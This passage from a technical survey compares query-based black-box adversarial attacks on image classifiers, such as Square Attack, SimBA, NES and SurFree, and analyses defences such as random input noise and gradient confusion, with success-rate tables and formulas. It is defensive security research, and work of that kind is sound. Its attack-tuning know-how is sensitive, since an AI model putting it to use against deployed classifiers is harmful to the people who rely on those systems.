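The bandit method's settings are a bigger worry. Sahu and colleagues reached a 77.5% success rate with it on ResNet-50 using at most 1,000 queries, compared with 25% here. Their perturbation limit was 0.05, which makes the attack easier, but poor tuning here may also have contributed to the gap. The table is good evidence that Square Attack is strong, but weaker evidence of how far behind a well-tuned gradient estimator would be.

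Square Attack could have done even better with its usual margin loss. Tariolle and Yger instead gave it a loss that depends only on the right class's probability. On ResNet-50 with 15,000 iterations, it succeeded on 85.0% of the images with this loss and on 98.7% with the margin loss. They attribute the gap to "class drift", in which the search lowers the right class's probability without settling on a wrong class to replace it. To prevent this, they run the attack briefly, find the most probable wrong class, and target that class from then on. With 10,000 iterations, this raised SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%.

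The remedy didn't help the bandit method, and Tariolle and Yger conclude that gradient estimation already provides the missing direction. They may be right, but a fixed target also has little time to help when an attack either succeeds early or fails.

On two adversarially trained ResNets, tested with 50 images each, Square Attack succeeded on 56% to 70% of the images and SimBA on 22% to 28%. Targeting a specific class made no significant difference. On the robust ResNet-50, only 9 or 10 of the 50 images took between 100 and 5,000 iterations to attack. On most of the others, the attack either succeeded sooner or failed, so a better search could change the outcome for few images.

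These rates may not carry over to deployed systems. Djilani and colleagues point out that researchers mostly test new black-box attacks against weak defences, and *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that the attacks do worse against commercial cloud services than published results suggest.

### The loss change over a whole step

Cosine similarity describes how the loss changes over a vanishingly small step. Square Attack instead measures what happens over the step it wants to take. For a proposed change d, the finite-step loss change is

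Δ(d) = f(x + d) − f(x)

On a smooth loss, a step d changes the loss by approximately g · d, where g is the gradient, plus a curvature term that grows with the square of the step's length. For tiny steps of equal length, ranking by the change in loss gives the same order as ranking by cosine similarity to the gradient, but for longer steps the two rankings can differ.

Take a loss with one input, f(t) = t + 2t² − 2t³, and start at t = 0. The slope there is 1, so the gradient points right. The loss changes as follows:

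| Step length | Change moving right | Change moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.118 | −0.078 |
| 1 | +1 | +3 |

Moving left lowers the loss at first, with a slope of −1, but a step of length 1 to the left raises the loss three times as much as the same step to the right. Moving right is better only for steps shorter than about 0.71. An attacker who estimates the slope from a pair of queries at ±0.1 gets 0.98, close to the true value of 1, and so chooses the worse direction for a step of length 1. A pair at ±1 gives −1, which has the wrong sign as an estimate of the slope but leads the attacker to choose the better direction for that step.

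An attacker who knows f(x) can measure Δ(d) with one query, which is a big advantage over alignment. A researcher with access to the model can put Δ(d) on a common scale by dividing it by the loss change from a white-box step of the same size. This ratio can exceed 1, and here it is 3. It also depends on the step length and the chosen loss, so it can only be used to compare attacks that start from the same image and use the same step length. The step with the largest immediate gain may also lead to a point where little further gain is possible.

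*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* comes close to this measure by plotting how much the correct class's probability falls as the step along a random direction gets longer. The probability tended to fall more steeply along DCT directions than along single pixels. Either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the probability for 98% of DCT directions but only 73% of pixel directions. If the loss were linear, one of the two would work unless the slope was exactly zero, so for the other 27% of pixels, either the slope was too weak to outweigh curvature or the change was too small to register.

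### Which explanation holds up?

Every Square Attack query is a candidate adversarial example, so the attack has the same early advantage as SignHunter on easy images. This advantage explains little on harder images, because if two attacks progress equally fast per query, the one that tests a candidate with every query finishes at most one batch of probes earlier. For the random gradient-free attack on Inception-v3, a batch was 51 queries, about 4% of the mean of 1,309.

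The shape of the proposals matters more. Suppose a square covers 400 pixels in one colour channel, where the gradient entries have similar sizes. Their sum is typically about 20 times the size of one entry if their signs are unrelated, but about 400 times if they all have the same sign, so a single query then produces a much larger change in the loss. But a gradient estimator can use the same structure, as the bandit method does with its tiles. Structure therefore better explains Square Attack's lead over plain NES than any lead over an estimator with a good prior.

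Large proposals give a more distinctive advantage, because a large change survives rounding and testing it also measures the effect of curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack can outperform white-box attacks that follow exact gradients. A better gradient estimate can't explain that result, although some models have gradients that are misleading at short range, which would handicap the white-box attacks. Hayes's experiments on the smoothing radius also suggest that larger changes help, since the paired attack needed fewer queries as the radius grew.

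### Accepted changes as an implicit gradient estimate

One answer is that these attacks do estimate the gradient g, but implicitly. If random search keeps only the changes that raise the loss, those changes tend to point along g. If the loss is also linear and the proposals have no preferred direction, the average of the kept changes points exactly along g.

On a linear loss, SimBA's perturbation is the sum of the directions it tries, each with the sign that lowers the correct class's probability. HopSkipJump uses the same kind of signed sum to estimate a boundary normal. SimBA's queries also show the size of each change in probability, so anyone with its query log could weight the signed directions by those sizes and get an ordinary gradient estimate without more queries.

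*Gradient is All You Need?* (2023) proves that consensus-based optimisation behaves like gradient descent with added randomness, even though it uses no derivatives. In this method, a group of trial points moves towards a weighted average that favours the best of them. A search can therefore follow the gradient without computing it, although the proof doesn't cover SimBA or Square Attack.

The table shows how good the implicit estimate is, assuming a constant gradient, an input the size of Inception-v3's, 10,000 queries, and proposals with no useful structure. The cosines follow from the formulas for exact and signed probes.

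| Method | Cosine of the total with g |
|---|---|
| Random probes, one-sided differences | 0.19 |
| Random probes, paired differences | 0.135 |
| SimBA, 1.5 queries per direction | 0.126 |
| Random search that keeps half its proposals | 0.109 |

SimBA and random search are both less well aligned with the gradient than explicit estimation is. SimBA discards the sizes of the loss changes it measures, and random search discards both those sizes and the information from rejected proposals. The reply is therefore correct but can't explain Square Attack's lead. Random search would do worse than explicit estimation on a linear loss with unstructured proposals, so its advantage has to come from the shape and size of the changes it makes to the image.

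### SurFree, and when an estimate is worth its queries

*SurFree* (2021) applies trial and error to models that return only a label. The attack starts from a point on the decision boundary, at distance d from the original image. It picks a random direction v perpendicular to the current perturbation and searches along a semicircle that bends towards v. The semicircle's diameter runs from the original image to the boundary point, so a point on it at angle α from the current perturbation lies only d cos α from the original. If the model mislabels that point, the attack has found a smaller perturbation with that query. It queries more points along the curve to look for the smallest one, then draws a new v.

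HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA pause to estimate the boundary normal, and *SurFree* plots the resulting plateaus, where queries accumulate without any reduction in distortion.

*CGBA* (2023) called SurFree the best untargeted attack of its kind but noted that it ignores the normal. CGBA keeps SurFree's semicircle but bends it towards an estimated normal instead of a random direction. *GSBAK* (2025) treated CGBA as the state of the art for label-only attacks.

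Estimating a gradient helps an attack only if it reduces distortion more than using the same queries without an estimate would. According to SciencePod's summary, *When does gradient estimation improve black-box adversarial attacks?* (Gesny, Giboulot and Furon, 2024) compares GeoDA, SurFree and CGBA. The paper uses the expected rates at which distortion falls to find a threshold Q*(k), the smallest number of estimation queries for which CGBA's expected distortion is below SurFree's after the same total number of queries. It also plots distortion on MNIST, with two schedules for how many queries CGBA uses for each estimate.

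A simpler calculation, which isn't theirs, shows how such a threshold can arise. Assume that the boundary is flat with normal n, and let C be the squared cosine between n and the current perturbation. The perturbation is then 1/√C times as long as the shortest possible one. On a flat boundary, the nearest boundary point in the plane of the search lies on the semicircle, because the lines from it to the two ends of the diameter meet at a right angle. Moving there changes the squared cosine to

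C + (n · v)²

For SurFree's random v, the added term averages (1 − C)/(D − 1). If CGBA builds v from q yes-or-no answers, using orthogonal probes perpendicular to the perturbation, the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (2/π)(q − 1). But if each semicircle search takes b queries, SurFree can try 1 + q/b directions while CGBA makes one estimate and one search. As long as each gain is small, CGBA comes out ahead when

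(2/π)(q − 1) > q/b, or q > 2b/(2b − π)

An attack that estimates the gradient needs two estimation queries to outperform one that doesn't when each search takes ten queries, and five when each search takes two. If a search took fewer than about 1.57 queries on average, no number of estimation queries would be enough. Restricting both attacks to the same subspace of smooth patterns doesn't change the threshold, because it multiplies both gains equally.

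GeoDA fares differently because it searches from the original image along the estimated normal alone, discarding the direction it already had. For MNIST's 784 pixels, these are the expected perturbation lengths after 100 queries, as multiples of the shortest possible one. GeoDA and CGBA use 90 queries for the estimate and ten for the search:

| Starting length | SurFree | GeoDA | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
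| 5 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 3.7, so no improvement | 1.81 |

GeoDA's estimate needs about 49 probes to match a perturbation five times the minimum length, and about 308 to match one twice the minimum length. The number of probes needed therefore rises as the attack progresses, which helps explain the plateaus. CGBA's perturbation also doesn't get shorter while it makes an estimate, so after 50 queries in the first example its length is still 5, while SurFree's is about 4.7.

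On a curved boundary, the normal at one point is less useful for locating the boundary farther along the semicircle. SurFree tests those distant points directly, so it could do better relative to CGBA than the flat-boundary calculation predicts, especially early in an attack, when the steps are long.

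## Does spoiling the estimate stop the attack?

Spoiling the estimate slows attacks and makes some of them fail, but the success rate doesn't fall in proportion to the estimate's alignment with the true gradient. A defender can spoil the estimate without retraining the classifier, by adding noise to each input or altering the scores it returns. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker has worse information for finding them.

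### How noise spoils a finite difference

Suppose the defender adds independent noise with standard deviation τ to every loss value. Let n₁ and n₂ be the noise in two answers. If the loss is linear, a one-sided difference with a unit-length probe gives

g · u + (n₁ − n₂)/s

The error has a typical size of √2 · τ/s, so halving the smoothing radius s doubles it. The slope g · u has a typical size of ‖g‖/√D at any radius. The error's mean square is therefore larger than the slope's by a factor of

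ρ = 2Dτ² / (s²‖g‖²)

and the squared alignment is q/((1 + ρ)D + q − 1), as for the errors considered earlier.

For an attack on Inception-v3 with 50 probes, a gradient of length 2 and the radius of about 0.052 that Cheng and colleagues used, a probe typically changes the loss by only 0.0002. If the noise τ is 0.001, ρ is 50 and the estimate's cosine with the true gradient falls from 0.0137 to 0.0019, the value a single exact probe would give. Yet on a logarithmic margin, noise of 0.001 changes the ratio of two class probabilities by only 0.1%.

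Making the radius ten times as large reduces ρ to 0.5 and raises the cosine back to 0.011 without extra queries, but it also increases the error from curvature. Averaging repeated answers would take 100 queries at each point to reduce ρ as much.

An attacker who estimates a gradient does better to query new directions than to repeat queries at the same point. With M answers per point, Q queries give a squared cosine of about Q/((M + ρ)D), as long as the number of probes is much smaller than D. This value is largest at M = 1.

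### Random Noise Defense

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds the noise to the input instead. For every query, the defender adds ν times a fresh standard Gaussian vector to the image before classifying it. With ν = 0.02, a pixel value typically moves by about five of its 256 levels.

Let the attacker's probes be Gaussian too, scaled by μ. On a linear loss, a probe typically changes the answer by μ‖g‖ and the defender's noise changes it by ν‖g‖, so

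ρ = 2(ν/μ)²

To reach the same cosine, the attacker needs three times as many probes if ν equals μ, and about 20,000 times as many if ν is 100 times μ. These multipliers don't depend on the gradient's length or the number of inputs.

Qin and colleagues also identify the ratio ν/μ as the key quantity. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that a defender needs a lower bound. An attack that takes at most a million queries could still take only a hundred.

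The experiments support the ratio more directly. NES almost never failed on a CIFAR-10 network when ν and μ were both 0.01, and attacks generally failed more often as ν/μ rose. But the attacker can't keep lowering the ratio by enlarging the probes. On Inception-v3, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from about 5% to 22.8% for NES and 25.7% for the bandit method.

The table gives success rates within 10,000 queries at an l-infinity limit of 0.05, with ν = 0.02 for the defence. Qin and colleagues tuned the probe size and the number of repeated queries in the attacker's favour.

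| Attack | ResNet-50 (ImageNet), undefended | ResNet-50, defended | WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10), undefended | WideResNet-28, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 75.5% | 99% | 95% |
| Bandit method | 98% | 46.4% | 97% | 52.2% |
| SignHunter | 97% | 68.6% | 97% | 77.4% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 89.9% | 98% | 88.4% |

Accuracy on clean images fell from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet and from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the ImageNet network on noisy images allowed a larger ν of 0.05 and reduced NES's success to 57.9%, but accuracy dropped to 71.15%.

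The noise probably affects the bandit method most because its two queries differ only by a small step around its running estimate, so the difference it measures is small compared with the noise. *Random Logit Scaling* repeated the test on ResNet-50 with the same noise and found a similar gap, with success rates of 83.8% for NES and 53.3% for the bandit method.

Repeating queries helps some attacks much more than others. In a test on ImageNet with ν = 0.02 and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers at each point barely changed NES's failure rate, which went from 76.2% to 78.1%. This fits the formula, under which repetition gains nothing. Square Attack's failure rate fell from 35.3% to 17.1%. A random search decides whether to keep each change from a single comparison, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong decision, whereas a gradient estimate already averages over many probes.

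### Priors when the answers are unreliable

Noise in the answers can't corrupt a surrogate's gradient, because the attacker computes it without querying the target. Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF, which tilts its probes towards that gradient, against three defences. One compresses each image as a JPEG, one transforms it at random, and one passes it through a denoising network. These are success rates within 10,000 queries, with an l2 limit of 16.4:

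| Defence | RGF | P-RGF | RGF with tiles | P-RGF with tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception-v3) | 97.7% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| JPEG compression | 41.5% | 61.4% | 70.4% | 81.1% |
| Input randomisation | 19.5% | 60.4% | 54.9% | 82.3% |
| Guided denoiser | 50.3% | 51.4% | 83.7% | 89.6% |

The surrogate added 41 percentage points under randomisation but only one under the denoiser. The noise calculation suggests a reason. If the surrogate's cosine with g is 0.05, the slope along it is about 26 times as steep as along a typical random direction, so the same noise distorts the measured slope much less. The surrogate added 20 points under JPEG compression, where rounding can also hide the effect of a small probe. A denoising network returns the same output each time for the same input, so the attacker has no random noise to overcome.

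Tiles also make the slopes steeper. If the tiles contain half of the gradient's squared length, a random probe among 7,500 tile values has a typical slope about four times that of an unrestricted probe, which cuts ρ by a factor of 18. This may be why tiles helped so much under randomisation. But they also added 33 points under the denoiser, where noise can't explain the gain.

P-RGF may even have given the surrogate too little weight, because it estimates the gradient's length from squared slopes, which noise inflates. With ρ = 50, the estimated length would be about seven times too large, making the surrogate's estimated cosine about seven times too small.

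The comparison has two weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues attacked the defended models with a smoothed version of the surrogate's gradient because it works better against them, but it may have suited some defences more than others. They also give no success rates for the surrogate alone, so the queries may have contributed little to the 60.4%.

### Gradient confusion

When a defense adds random noise to the scores, averaging repeated queries roughly recovers the original scores. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, instead change the scores by a fixed rule, so repeating a query returns the same misleading scores.

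The attacker tries to lower a loss equal to the top class's probability minus the runner-up's. For each query, the defence computes how every class score depends on every pixel. It then looks for altered probabilities that minimise the inner product between the gradient of the true loss and the gradient of the loss the attacker sees, ideally making it negative. The altered probabilities must keep the same top class, and the absolute changes may total at most 0.5. The problem is hard to solve exactly because the altered probabilities also determine the gradient the defence is trying to shape, so Javeri and colleagues use the original network's derivatives as an approximation.

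During Square Attack runs on ten ImageNet images, the angle between the two gradients ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many values near 50. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the mean angle stayed around 25 to 28 degrees, a cosine of about 0.9. The defence was meant to make the gradients oppose each other, but the exposed gradient still pointed broadly in the right direction.

Even so, the attacks succeeded much less often. The table gives success rates for l-infinity attacks within 1,000 queries at a perturbation limit of 0.05, with ν = 0.01 for Random Noise Defense. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defense from 2022, reshapes the loss into a wave so that it slopes the wrong way in places.

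| Attack and network | Undefended | Random noise | AAA | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 99.4% | 80.5% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 99.0% | 66.5% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandit method, ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 41.5% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Bandit method, ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 87.1% | 45.6% | 37.9% | 35.7% |

Gradient confusion does not reduce accuracy, because the predicted label never changes, but it does distort the probabilities. On ImageNet, their absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 for random noise. The 0.58 average exceeds the limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after optimising them. Each answer also takes about 15% longer to compute.

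### Gradient masking

A low cosine may mean only that one estimator has failed. This is called gradient masking when the model's outputs no longer provide a useful gradient but adversarial examples remain as close to the original inputs as before. Fu and colleagues note that many such defences looked strong until someone designed an attack for them.

The objection is especially serious for defences that never change the label. *Random Logit Scaling*, which multiplies the scores by a random factor, and Fu and colleagues' defence both leave label-only attacks unaffected, as their papers acknowledge. *Random Logit Scaling* argues that such attacks need thousands of queries, but Liu and colleagues' attack took a median of 39 on ResNet-50, and gradient confusion would have returned the same labels.

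Defenders also test their defences against attackers who know about them. Fu and colleagues ran variants of Square Attack on WideResNet-50 with 2,500 queries per image, using 1,000 images that the undefended network classified correctly. An attack that reverses direction when progress stalls reduced accuracy under one version of AAA from 73.4% to 22.2%. Under random noise with ν = 0.02, accuracy stayed between 53% and 56% for every variant, but none of them averaged the outputs of repeated queries. *Random Logit Scaling* tested averaging on a CIFAR-10 network. Averaging ten outputs per point, with ten times as many queries allowed, raised Square Attack's success against random noise with ν = 0.01 from 56.8% to 82.7%.

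Fu and colleagues' defence makes the returned loss jump between two branches, so a change that helps the attack can seem to hurt it. The defended network's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 60.9% when Square Attack was modified to sometimes accept changes that seemed worse. But the modified attack is weak even without the defence. It left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, whereas ordinary Square Attack left it with 1.6%. The 60.9% figure is therefore poor evidence of how the defence would fare against a strong attack.

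Javeri and colleagues tried averaging and direction reversal against gradient confusion on ViT-B/16, and their tests have a similar weakness. They report the higher of the two success rates, 30.1%, as the worst case, but ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% on that network. Averaging can't help against a defence that always returns the same output for the same input, so it only uses up queries.

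### Did success fall by the expected amount?

The effect of random noise on NES depends on the probe size. Suppose the tuned attack on ResNet-50 used μ = 0.01, about the largest value that worked well. With ν = 0.02, the formula then gives a ninefold increase in probes for one-sided differences and a threefold increase for pairs, which divide the noise by 2μ instead of μ. Undefended attacks took 1,032 queries on average. If query counts follow an exponential distribution, as assumed earlier for RGF, success within 10,000 queries should fall to 66% with one-sided differences or 96% with pairs. The measured rate was 75.5%, between the two predictions.

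With μ = 0.001, as in the test of repeated queries, the attacker should need at least 200 times as many probes. Fewer than 5% of attacks should then succeed within the limit, but 23.8% did. The exponential assumption probably understates how many images are easy enough to attack with a very poor direction. Noise can also flip a label by itself, which becomes more likely when an attacker sends thousands of queries.

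Gradient confusion, by contrast, hinders attacks more than expected. An angle of 27 degrees multiplies the attacker's cosine by 0.89, which should raise the number of queries by about a quarter. Even an angle of 50 degrees should only multiply the number of queries by 2.4. On ResNet-18, undefended Square Attack took 112 queries on average, so nearly all attacks should still have succeeded within 1,000 queries, but more than two thirds failed.

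The successful attacks on that network took only 11 queries on average, which suggests that the search either succeeded almost immediately or got stuck. A search gets stuck if it accepts a point whose returned loss is falsely low, because real improvements then look worse. The angle between two gradients at a point doesn't measure such jumps in the returned loss.

AAA is further evidence that the angle is a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed. It left the exposed gradient within about 10 degrees of the true one on CIFAR-10, and near zero degrees on ImageNet, yet it more than halved Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18. On ViT-B/16, Square Attack's success rate was 26.7% against AAA, compared with 33.8% against gradient confusion.
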